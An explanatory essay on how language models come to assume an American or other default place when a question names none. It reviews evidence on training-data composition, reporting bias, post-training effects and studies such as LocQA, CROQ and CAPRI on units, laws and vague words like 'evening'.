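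Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by address endings such as .de or .jp, and in 2026 Europe has 29.7% of all pages, Asia 8.9% and Africa 0.6%, though almost a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. But 45% of pages have addresses ending in .com or .net, which could be from anywhere. Many of these pages are on American sites, so North America appears to have only 1.6%.

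Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the content in C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). A blogger in Manila may well use an American host, so this figure overstates how much Americans wrote.

Nayeem and Rafiei's method breaks a text into phrases of two to five words and checks whether each is more common in American or British books. It told American news articles from British ones 93% of the time. In six collections of training text, between 72% and 80% of the text leaned American by this measure. The test allows only two answers, so an Indian or Nigerian writer who spells "colour" with a "u" counts towards the British side, and a Filipino who learned American spelling counts towards the American one. Hosting and spelling are flawed measures for different reasons, but both show that the United States dominates,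 as does *AboutMe*, where people stated their own locations. American dominance is therefore hard to doubt, even if nobody can put an exact figure on it.

Text about a place may be written by people from elsewhere. Gururangan and colleagues note that an Anglo-American perspective dominates English Wikipedia, although its articles cover the whole world. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that web images from African countries often reflect Western rather than local perspectives. Evidence on images can't establish how much writing about food or weather comes from outsiders, but a similar problem could easily arise there. A visitor who flies from Manchester to Singapore in January may write about how hot it is, while a resident who is used to the heat sees no reason to mention it. A model that learns from the visitor's post gets an accurate description of how Singapore feels to someone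 from Manchester, but not of how it feels to a resident.

### The ordinary goes unwritten

The resident's silence is an example of reporting bias, the tendency to write down the unusual and leave out the ordinary. This bias distorts what a reader or a model would infer from how often things appear in text.

Suppose a city has 350 hot days a year and 15 cool ones. A lifelong resident posts about the weather on 1 in 100 hot days and on half of the cool ones. That makes 3.5 posts a year about heat and 7.5 about cool weather, so 68% of her posts describe weather that occurs on 4% of days. Her posts are all true, but a model that learned about the city only from her and people who post as she does would greatly overestimate how often the weather is cool.

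Similarly, someone who eats plain rice twice a day has little reason to describe how it tastes, but might write three paragraphs about a wedding banquet or a restaurant that burned the rice. Writers mention habits in passing more often than they mention sensations. Thousands of recipes, for example, end with "serve with rice". A model can learn from these that people eat rice with the dish, but not whether they find the rice sweet, bland or comforting.

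Locals tend not to write down what they take for granted, so a collection written entirely by local people would still misstate daily life. Outsiders are more useful than they first appear because they do record these things. A visitor from Manchester, for example, will describe an ordinary Singaporean breakfast in detail. But she describes how it tastes to a newcomer, so the most detailed accounts of an ordinary meal may come from people who found it strange. Replacing her posts with local ones would remove her point of view, but also some of the only descriptions of the breakfast.

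Reporting bias affects Leeds too, since few people there post about a bedroom at a pleasant 18 °C. But where people write a lot, ordinary experiences have more chances to be mentioned, for instance in a forum argument about heating bills.

### What developers do not publish

Much of this evidence comes from public collections, which researchers can search. Some developers release everything their models learned from, but the leading commercial developers do not. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how the builders of the OLMo models published their training text as a collection called Dolma. By contrast, *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that OpenAI has not published the exact details of GPT-4's training data, and *Alignment Debt* (2025) reports that later proprietary models also came without a breakdown of their data.

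Developers tend to disclose only general information about their training data. Cohere lists public web text and code, material from specialised data vendors, examples from human annotators and synthetic data, which is text that models generate for training. Wilson and colleagues put synthetic text at around 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4.

For the strongest models of late 2026, the public does not know how much of the training text is English, which books and archives the developers licensed, or how many times they trained the model on each source. The developers may have corrected some of the web's imbalance, or made it worse. When such a model answers a question from Singapore as if it came from Leeds, an outsider can't tell whether the training text had too few Singaporean pages, or had plenty but post-training taught the model to answer differently.

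## Which place does a model assume when the question names none?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what temperature is comfortable for a bedroom and gives no hint of where she lives. The model's answer depends on which places it associates with such a question and on what it has learned about bedrooms in each of them. As a formula:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(place | question) × P(answer | question, place)

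P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the results for every possible place. Each factor matches one of the failures described earlier. A model may be wrong about bedrooms in Singapore, or it may be right about them but give Singapore almost no weight.

The formula describes the model's answers but may not describe what happens inside the model, which can write an answer without first selecting a place. But researchers can read something like the place weights from a model's internal activity. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries through small open models. They picked out the internal features that best distinguished one country from another and averaged them to give each country a profile. They then gave Google's Gemma-2-9B creative-writing prompts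 that named no country, and compared its activity on each response with the profiles. The closest match was the United States for 33.1% of responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. An even split would give each country about 4.5%.

Every response had to match one of the 22 countries, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, so these figures don't measure how often the model sets its stories in America or Britain. They do suggest which countries it defaults to most. Rarely defaulting to a country also seems to be a separate problem from lacking knowledge about it. When the researchers artificially strengthened the features for Thailand, model judges usually found the responses more faithful to Thai culture than responses to a prompt that just included "I am from Thailand". The model evidently had knowledge about Thailand that it wasn't using.

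### How 60% becomes 100%

Here is an invented example. Suppose 60% of the passages about comfortable bedrooms in the training text give the temperature as 20 °C, 25% give it as 24 °C and 15% as 27 °C, with each figure coming from a different group of places. A base model that has learned these shares perfectly assigns the three answers probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. What users see then depends on how the program picks an answer:

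| Method | 20 °C | 24 °C | 27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion to the probabilities | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Square the probabilities, then sample | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Always take the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the middle row, the squares are 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225. They add up to 0.445, and dividing each by that total turns them back into shares. Setting the sampling temperature (which controls randomness and is unrelated to heat) to 0.5 instead of 1 has the same effect on the shares for a one-word answer.

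Sharpening the shares like this can give more people a suitable answer. If the people asking are divided in the same way as the passages, always saying 20 °C gives a person her own group's answer 60% of the time, while sampling in proportion does so only 44.5% of the time. But if the model always says 20 °C, the errors always fall on the same people. Someone who is comfortable at 27 °C never gets a suitable answer, whereas under sampling she would get one 15% of the time.

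The advantage also depends on the askers resembling the people who wrote the training text, and the composition of that text gives little reason to expect that they do. If 20% of askers were comfortable at 20 °C, 30% at 24 °C and 50% at 27 °C, always answering 20 °C would be right 20% of the time, and sampling would be right 27% of the time. Averaging the temperatures in the passages would be no better, because it gives about 22 °C, which no passage recommends.

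### Questions whose answers change at the border

Researchers can't directly observe a model's place weights in an ordinary chat, but its answers to some questions reveal them. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number, for example, is probably not assuming France. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a test built from 44 questions of this kind, including the legal drinking age, the type of electric plug used in homes and the shape of a stop sign. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages, and the language is the only clue to the place. They recorded 2,156 correct answers, one to each question for each of 49 locales (a locale is a country paired with one of its languages).

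The team put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and measured how often the American answer turned up in languages other than English. A simple count would be unfair, because countries sometimes share an answer. LocQA gives Indonesia's drinking age as 21, for example, the same as in the United States, so "21" is a correct answer to an Indonesian speaker. The US-bias score therefore subtracts the coincidences:

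US bias = share of responses containing the American answer − share expected by coincidence

For each question, the expected share is the fraction of the language's locales where the American answer is also right. If it were right in 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, the expected share would be 25%. Mor-Lan and colleagues average the score over the questions in each language and then over the 11 languages, so that Spanish doesn't count for more than Hebrew just because more countries use it.

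On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, against the 26% expected by coincidence, for a bias of 24 percentage points. Individual models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 42 points (Grok 4). The American answers took several forms:

- Intrusion (17.5% of responses): the model gives the correct local answer but adds the American one. Asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model said that it depended on the location, then listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.
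- Selection (8.7%): several answers are valid for the language, and the model prefers the one that the United States shares. A Spanish question about the emergency number got "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain.
- Erasure (6.5%): the American answer replaces the local one. A French question about when the constitution was signed got the date of the American constitution.

In another 1.4% of responses, the model explained the local answer by comparing it with the United States, which the team call framing. Most of the remaining American answers were coincidences.

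The 50% figure is therefore less serious than it sounds. The Korean reply is roughly what a careful person would say to a stranger, and the user can find her own code in it. Erasure is much more harmful but less common. The score also penalizes lists, because the expected share assumes a single answer, while a model that lists five countries has five chances to include the American one. Even so, it is revealing that the additional country is so often the United States.

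The judge model found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of responses, with rates from 5% to 51% depending on the model. Such responses lower a model's US-bias score without showing that it assumes the right place, so the score favors evasive models. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left these responses out, the ranking of the models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

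LocQA also shows which countries dominate within a language. In English, models over-represented American answers and under-represented those of South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Locales with more speakers tended to be better represented, but with steeply diminishing returns, and population explained only 41% of the variation between locales.

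LocQA has a gap that affects the bedroom question. It covers English in seven countries, but not in Singapore or India, which it includes only in Chinese and Hindi respectively. So it can't measure how much weight a model gives either country when a resident asks in English, as a great many do.

The size of the bias depends on the topic. It was 30 points for questions about the state and country, 7 for leisure and culture, and 5 for law. The low figure for leisure and culture is weak evidence that the American default is also small for food and comfort, because that category has only three questions, about football World Cups, the average number of children per family and the retirement age.

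American assumptions also turn up in answers to real users. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 English questions from people's conversations with chatbots and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. About 9% of the answers took an American perspective that nothing in the question called for. The overall rate was no lower, at 13%, when the models could search the web.

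This 9% isn't comparable with LocQA's 50%. Many of the real questions have the same answer everywhere, such as whether lithium batteries in e-cigarettes can explode. The rate among questions that depend on place is presumably higher. Ceron and colleagues also asked only in English, and some English-language users are American, so an American answer will often suit them.

### When the model has to choose

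*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduces CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions), a set of 1,320 open questions about culture, 20 on each of 66 subjects, translated into 24 languages. A typical question asks what values shape family life "in region/place", then adds: "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The questions have no right answer, and a judge model records which places each response mentions, up to five.

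The eight models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official, in 43% to 78% of cases depending on the model. Japan and the United States stood out among the other choices. The counts below leave out mentions of a country in its own official language, so they exclude Japan in answers to Japanese questions and the United States in answers to English ones.

| Model | Countries of the question's language | Japan | United States |
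|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

Japan leads in five models, the United States leads in two, and they tie in Gemini. In total, Japan has 13,261 mentions and the United States has 9,518.

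"Obsessed" is a little strong, though. Much of Japan's lead comes from English questions, because the tally includes their 2,893 mentions of Japan but excludes their 2,028 mentions of the United States. Without English and Japanese, Japan still leads the United States by 10,368 mentions to 8,782. It leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages, including Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and the United States leads in the other 11, including Korean, Persian and Swahili. But even in English, the models chose Japan more often than the United States, which no count of web pages or speakers would lead anyone to expect.

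The language of a question affects the places in the answer much more for some languages than for others. Countries where the language is official made up 83% of the results in Assamese, 36% in Russian and 31% in English. Languages with less text on the web also tended to produce a narrower range of countries, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between a language's share of Common Crawl and the number of different countries in the answers. In terms of the formula, a question in Assamese gives the model much more information about the place than a question in English does. An English speaker in Singapore therefore depends more on the model's default than an Assamese speaker in Assam does.

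### Why one test finds America and the other Japan

LocQA lets a model assume a place, whereas CROQ tells it to choose one. An instruction to choose may favor interesting places over typical ones, as it might with people. Someone in Leeds who is asked what people eat for breakfast will probably describe a British breakfast. If she is told to pick a country first, she may well pick Japan because it makes a more interesting answer.

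This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Doing so would mean giving the same models the same questions with and without the instruction to choose. The two tests also differ in other ways that could matter:

- LocQA's judge looks only for the American answer and for answers valid where people speak the language. If a model answered a Spanish question with a fact about Japan, LocQA would usually miss it.
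- LocQA asks mostly about laws, institutions and language, and CROQ asks about everything from folklore to industry.
- CROQ's models are mostly smaller or older than the strongest ones in LocQA.

Tests that ask about values without telling the model to pick a country are more like LocQA. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave a values questionnaire to eight models from American, Chinese and French developers. When the prompt named no culture, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that different models cluster around a shared default that is far from the values of many countries.

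LocQA is the better guide to default answers, since people who ask about their bedrooms rarely tell the model to choose a country. But neither LocQA nor CROQ has questions about sensation, so applying their results to taste or warmth is an inference.

A model could assume the same place in questions about local facts and in questions about comfort, but the assumption would be much harder to detect from its answers about comfort. In LocQA, the probability of an answer given a place is close to 0 or 1, because a country has one emergency number, or at most a few, so the answer reveals the place. People in the same city disagree about how warm a bedroom should be, so a model that answers 20 °C could be assuming someone in Leeds, or someone in Singapore who likes strong air-conditioning.

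### When in training the default forms

One might expect post-training to sharpen whatever the base model has learned. When developers train a model to earn high ratings, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the relationship between ratings and probabilities that underlies one common family of methods. Rearranged, it says:

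new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the best-rated answer gets all the probability, even if a large minority of raters preferred another answer.

Raters also seem to prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to favour answers that were already likely under the base model, even over equally correct ones. Suppose the answers are equally good in every other way, and the rating is β times the logarithm of the old probability. Then e^(rating / β) equals the old probability, and the new probability is proportional to the square of the old one. The bedroom shares go from 60%, 25% and 15% to 81%, 14% and 5%, as in the table above, even though the sampling temperature is unchanged.

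A loss of variety that arises in this way is part of the model itself. *PRISM* (2026) argues that variety in general depends on the post-training data and on what the model has learned, not only on how the program picks its words. But the loss isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found cases where a model's answers varied more than the data it was supposed to match.

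The evidence on places only partly fits this theory. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They first gave both versions three examples that mentioned no place, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the base models would answer in the right format. US bias was higher after post-training in every model family.

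But the post-trained models also offered more answers per question, and US bias rose with the number of answers (a correlation of 0.95). They also tended to spread their answers more evenly among the countries that share a language, which sharpening would not do. Post-training seems to have taught these models to cover several countries, usually including the United States. For a user in Madrid, a list that includes Spain is better than a confident answer for Mexico, even though the list can raise the US-bias score.

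Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pairs of base and post-trained models on their 1,320 English questions. On average, mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and those of the United States from 299 to 343. The base models gave no usable place for 243 questions, compared with 13 for the post-trained models, so some increase was to be expected. Per 100 questions with a usable place, mentions of Japan rose from 14 to 26, while those of the United States fell from 28 to 26.

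The base models already named the United States most often, and post-training brought Japan level with it. Japan gained in all eight models, while the United States gained in four and lost in four. The result for the United States is therefore weaker than the paper's summary that post-training sharply increased both. The post-trained models named more countries in total but spread their mentions less evenly.

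Sharpening alone can't explain Japan's rise, because it would widen the gap between places. If one place starts with twice the probability of another, squaring both probabilities makes the ratio 4:1. Here the ratio fell from 2:1 to about 1:1. Something in post-training must favour Japan in particular, or the sort of answer for which Japan is a good choice.

OLMo's developers release intermediate versions of their models, which helps narrow down when this happens. The table shows mentions in answers to the same English questions from the base model, the model after training on example answers, and the finished model.

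| Model | Country | Base | After example answers | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| | United States | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| | United States | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| | United States | 186 | 212 | 171 |

The largest changes come when the models are trained on example answers, before they are trained on ratings. This is further evidence against an explanation based on raters' tastes, at least for these models. The smaller OLMo 2 model moved heavily towards the United States and OLMo 3 towards Japan, so the effect probably depends on the particular examples rather than on post-training in general.

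The base models can't reliably follow an instruction to choose a country, so they got a different prompt, with worked examples in which the answer began by choosing one. The researchers discarded answers that copied the countries in the examples, but the examples may have influenced the rest. As a check, they gave the same prompt to three finished OLMo models, and Japan and the United States were still prominent in the answers. The base version of OLMo 3 gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions, but those missing answers are far too few to explain an elevenfold increase in mentions of Japan.

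Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a model to label 5.6 million items of training data, including most of the examples used to fine-tune OLMo 3. They found cultural content in 12% of the fine-tuning prompts, compared with 65% of a sample of multilingual web text. Much of the rest of the fine-tuning data is mathematics. The true drop between web text and fine-tuning may be smaller, because the web text wasn't OLMo's own and the sample gave small languages far more space than they have on the web. But if only a small part of post-training concerns how people live, that part could strongly influence which places a model prefers.

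The frequency of Japan in the training examples doesn't seem to fully explain why OLMo 3 chooses it so often. Sahu and colleagues found India more often than any other place in the cultural part of those examples, yet after training on them the model chose Japan about four times as often as India. They labelled only the prompts, in 114 languages, so Japan may still be common in the answers or in the English part.

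The training text offers a more direct explanation for the American default. Among the English web pages that Sahu and colleagues labelled as cultural and linked to a place, 18% concerned the United States, well ahead of any other country; 8% concerned India and 4% the United Kingdom. Later steps can increase that lead, leave it unchanged or, as in four of the eight pairs above, reduce it.

Post-training can also create a national preference where a test of the base model finds almost none. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models invented disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the preference shifted in the direction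 one would guess from the developer's home country. Western models moved against China, and most Chinese models moved towards it.

A model could easily take a country's side in a dispute without assuming that the user lives there, or the reverse. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences that their questions didn't bring out. But their results make it harder to attribute every preference a finished model shows to the training text.

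Most likely, the American default starts in the training text, and post-training changes how it appears and sometimes leads the model to favour another place too. All the evidence comparing stages of training comes from open models, mostly small ones, because the developers of the leading commercial models don't release their base versions.

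## Does a model adapt when it can tell who is asking?

A model's default answer matters most when the conversation contains no clues about who is asking, but there often are some. Someone who asks whether 26 °C is too warm for a bedroom may already have mentioned her HDB flat (the public housing where most Singaporeans live) or typed a Singaporean phone number. If the model uses such clues, its default hardly affects her.

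Picking up a clue and using it are separate steps, though. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested each step using units of measurement. Units aren't sensations, but most countries have standard ones, so the researchers could mark answers right or wrong.

### Guessing the country and choosing the unit

The CAPRI dataset contains 4,992 short English conversations in which a user talks to a chatbot about a picture and then asks a question about it. The questions are about temperature, distance, speed, room size, price, time of day or quantity. In one conversation, the user gives a name and a phone number, then asks what temperature a thermometer shows. The American version uses James and (302) 555-0182, and the French one uses Antoine and 06 12 34 56 78. The versions cover ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel,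 Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each conversation also comes in six forms that give away different amounts about the user:

| Level | What the model sees before the question |
|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing |
| Neutral | A conversation with no hint of a country, such as "an online platform" instead of a shop's name |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, such as a French name |
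| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, such as a French phone number |
| Full conversation | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Country stated | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

At each level, the models had two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the question with a number and a unit. The prompt for the second task asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background but did not tell the model to work out the country first. A model that did both steps properly would follow the formula from the previous section, using the conversation as evidence about the place. The country task tests the weights the model gives to different places, and the unit task tests the resulting answer.

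Miao and colleagues graded only the unit, so an answer of 12 °C to a French user whose thermometer showed 40 °C would count as correct. They left out distance and room size for British users because Britain mixes metric and imperial units for both.

The seven models tested were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, three sizes of Google's open Gemma 4, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B. None is among the strongest models of late 2026.

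With no cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it nearly perfect. They chose the right unit 30 to 60% of the time without cues, since a model can be right by luck, but this improved much more slowly as cues were added. Even with the full conversation, they chose the right unit less often than they named the right country. Stating the country narrowed this gap for every model family except Llama.

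A short instruction showed that the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. When the prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering, the best model in each family that can reason step by step chose the right unit about as often as it had named the right country, or more often. Reasoning without that instruction helped less. Even with the instruction, the smaller models chose the right unit clearly less often than they had named the right country.

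The written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Miao and colleagues counted how often a model explicitly linked the user's country to its choice of unit, as in "the user is from China, so…". With the instruction, the larger Qwen model did this 97% of the time and the smaller one 71%. For the three Gemma models, from largest to smallest, the figures were 93%, 37% and 3%. These counts are probably too low, because the method counted only answers with linking words such as "so" and "therefore". Of ten Qwen answers left out of the count, nine made the link without such words.

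People don't do this perfectly either. The researchers paid people who had lived in each country to take the chatbot's place, and these annotators chose the right unit in 91% of conversations with cues from that country. That figure is inflated because the researchers had removed annotators whose answers were mostly wrong. Annotators from the other nine countries were right in 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a check.

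CAPRI also treats a cue as stronger evidence than it may be in real life. Someone called Antoine may live in Boston and want Fahrenheit, and someone called Wei may be asking about a bedroom in Leeds. A model that adapted to every name would sometimes do worse than one that ignored names. Stating the country avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that telling GPT models which culture to answer for left the bias in their answers about values unchanged or increased it for 19–29% of countries and territories.

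### American users, metric units

Without cues, the models did not consistently default to an American user. Asked to name the user's country from the question alone, they most often answered that they didn't know. When they did name a country, it was most often the United States. The smaller Qwen model did not name a country, while the larger one named the United States 94% of the time.

Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use for temperature or distance. Gemini gave every price in dollars, though, and the other models did much the same.

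The frequency of units in web text explains only some of this. Miao and colleagues searched large text collections with infini-gram, a tool that counts words and phrases. Metric units made up about 60% of the mentions for temperature and distance and about half for room size, but about 70% of the mentions for speed were imperial. The currency counts fit the models' answers better. "USD" appeared 113 million times, about twice as often as all other tested currencies combined (58 million).

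A weak American default could produce all three results, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Suppose a model gives the United States a weight of 40% and divides the other 60% among countries that use Celsius. Its best guess for the country is the United States, but its best guess for the unit is Celsius, because the other countries' shares add up to 60%. For prices, the shares don't add up because most countries have their own currency, so the dollar is the best guess at 40%. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, so even a weak preference could look like certainty.

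However, the preference for metric units can't be absolute in every model. Under CAPRI's rules, a program that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations that have a correct unit, while the models were right in only 30 to 60%.

A model that recommends 18 °C to a user in Singapore and 64 °F to an American has adapted the unit for their convenience but given both the same advice.

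### When the language is the clue

CAPRI's conversations are in English, so the language offers little clue to the user's country. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated the price conversations for South Korea, France and Brazil into Korean, French and Portuguese, and gave them to the larger Qwen model. It could now name the country almost every time, even from the question alone. But it still gave 29% of prices in dollars when given only the question, and 5% when given the full conversation.

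Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar gap in a test that offered one American and one local answer to each question. Models usually did more than 10 percentage points better when the prompt stated the user's country than when the local language was the only clue. This difference, which they call the explicit–implicit localization gap, reached 68 points for the small multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for Gemma 2 27B against 35 for the 9B version, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B against 37 for the 8B version.

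Adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, greatly reduced the gap. This is more encouraging than the result in CAPRI, where one cue had much less effect on which unit the model chose. But this task was also easier, because the question was already in the local language and the model only had to pick between two answers.

A model may answer questions about a local culture poorly in the local language because it is worse at that language, even if the language helps it draw on local knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates these effects by giving about 80 models two sets of questions, one about local culture and one unrelated to culture, in English and in the local language. For example, if switching from English to Turkish lowers a model's score by 15 points on the general questions but only 5 on questions about Turkey, Turkish has given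 it a relative advantage of 10 points on local knowledge. Across 13 locales, the study found such an advantage in nearly every setting.

Better training in a language could therefore improve local answers without teaching the model any new facts about the place. But it would do little to help the many people in Singapore who ask in English.

### When evening starts and how many is "some"

Unlike units, words such as "evening" and "some" have no official definition, so they are closer to "warm". CAPRI includes both kinds of word, and earlier surveys suggest roughly how much people differ.

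For *Good Night at 4 pm?!*, Shwartz (2022) asked 349 online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when each part of the day begins and ends. Part of her inspiration was a misunderstanding she describes in UBC Language Sciences' interview *Good night at 4 pm?!* (2022). An American friend suggested sightseeing in the afternoon, and she asked why so late. He meant any time after noon, but she was thinking of the Hebrew equivalent, which people typically use for later in the day.

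The workers largely agreed about morning but disagreed more about afternoon and evening. On average, night began at 6:59 pm in the United States, 6:22 pm in Italy, 4:49 pm in India and 3:16 pm in Brazil. The Brazilian figure is early partly because Portuguese uses *noite* for both evening and night. Averaging clock times can also distort the figures. If some people say night starts at midnight and the calculation treats midnight as hour 0, their answers pull the average back towards the afternoon.

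Some of these differences come from the sun rather than culture. Shwartz ran the survey in October, when the sun set at 6:30 pm on average in Washington and Rome and at 5:52 pm in New Delhi, and several workers said their answers would change with the season. Habits also matter. *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (2018) found that people in Britain wished each other good night on Twitter at 7:49 pm on average and Canadians at 9:10 pm, while people in southern Europe did so later.

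Shwartz also tried to estimate these hours from Wikipedia by counting which clock times appear near each word. The results agreed with the survey for 90% of the minutes of the day in Italian, but for only 65% in Portuguese. In Finnish, 82% of the matches involved the word for night, and the method produced a night 20 hours long. This is reporting bias again, since how often people write about night is a poor guide to how long it lasts.

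Quantity words can differ in meaning between languages too. Stateva, Stepanov and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, asked 108 people how well such words described groups of different sizes. English speakers accepted "some" for anything from 3% to about 80% of a group. Speakers of French, German and Slovenian accepted their equivalents only up to just under 50%. The words for "half", "most" and "almost all" had largely the same meaning in all four languages. With 25 to 30 people per language, the exact limits are uncertain, but the difference for "some" is large.

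In CAPRI, the models were shown pictures of clocks and of groups of objects, and chose one word from a list of five. The questions had no right answers, so Miao and colleagues measured how often the answer changed with the user's country. Their inter-culture divergence score is the share of country pairs that get different answers to the same question in otherwise identical conversations. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If a model's answer is "evening" for seven countries and "night" for three, 7 × 3 = 21 pairs differ, and the score for that question is 47%.

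Scores generally rose with more cues about the user, and rose further with an instruction to infer the user's background first. For some models, they fell when the user explicitly stated the country. A higher score shows only that the model treats countries differently. It doesn't show that people there would agree with the answers, because CAPRI has no human answers to these questions.

Some of the models' shifts had little to do with culture. The cues moved Gemini's answers mostly in the same direction across countries. When Gemini was given ten clocks showing times from 11 am to 8 pm, the first cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and a second cue moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven.

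Miao and colleagues also measured how often adding cues about a country changed the model's answer from the one it gave in the neutral conversation. A low figure may mean that the model's default answers already fit that country. The table gives the figures for the largest model in each of three families.

| Model | Cue | Lowest | United States | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Implied | China, India, Iran: 4.5% | 6.8% | France: 7.6% |
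| | Stated | China, Israel: 1.5% | 3.8% | United States: 3.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Implied | China, India, Japan: 7.6% | 8.3% | France: 9.8% |
| | Stated | India: 5.3% | 9.8% | United States: 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Implied | South Korea: 5.3% | 9.8% | Brazil: 10.6% |
| | Stated | Brazil: 6.1% | 6.8% | China: 11.4% |

The differences between countries are weak evidence of which user a model assumes, because each figure comes from 132 answers and has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. The United States never has the lowest figure, which is surprising if models assume an American user, but Britain and France never have it either. Miao and colleagues also point out that China is closest to the default of Qwen, a Chinese model. When the user stated the country, though, Qwen's "closest" and "most alien" countries differed by only three answers, with two changed for China and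 five for the United States. Brazil is either the farthest from Gemini's default or the closest to it, depending on the kind of cue, which could easily be chance. A low figure can also mean that the model ignored the cue.

These results suggest that a model that defaults to American laws or prices may not default to American meanings for every vague word. They are too noisy to show which country's sense of "evening" the model uses.

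### Being wrong in someone else's units

CAPRI doesn't check the numbers, so a model could do well on it and still mislead people. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) did test the numbers. They asked seven open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Aya families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for GDP per person in 148 countries, food prices, and distances between cities.

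At first, the models could choose the units. For GDP, they used dollars 80% of the time and the country's own currency 17% of the time. For food, they always used pounds for the United States and kilograms elsewhere. They always gave distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan in kilometres, and gave distances in the United States in miles 73% of the time. So the models adapted their units for food and distance to the place in the question, which may not be where the user lives.

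The researchers then asked for the same facts in other units. They scored the answers by how far off they were, capping each error at 100%:

score = 100 × (1 − average error)

A score of 76 means the answers were off by 24% on average. For GDP, the average score was 63 in dollars, 53 in euros, 39 in the country's own currency and about 1 in Sudanese pounds. Llama 3.3 scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but only 29 on the same prices per pound. Asking in the language that matches the currency didn't solve the problem. For questions in Korean, three of the models scored 27 to 38 points lower in won than in dollars.

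Bui and colleagues see a bias towards rich countries, since the larger models did much better with those countries' currencies. Part of that pattern may come from exchange rates, though a user in Sudan gets a useless number either way. In 2021 a dollar was worth about 0.85 euros and 1,149 won, so a model that gave the correct dollar figure without converting it would score about 82 in euros and almost 0 in won. The food prices suggest a similar effect. For American food, the models scored 66 in pounds, 62 in *funt*, an obsolete Russian unit slightly lighter than a pound, and 57 in kilograms. They can hardly have seen more American prices per *funt* than per kilogram.

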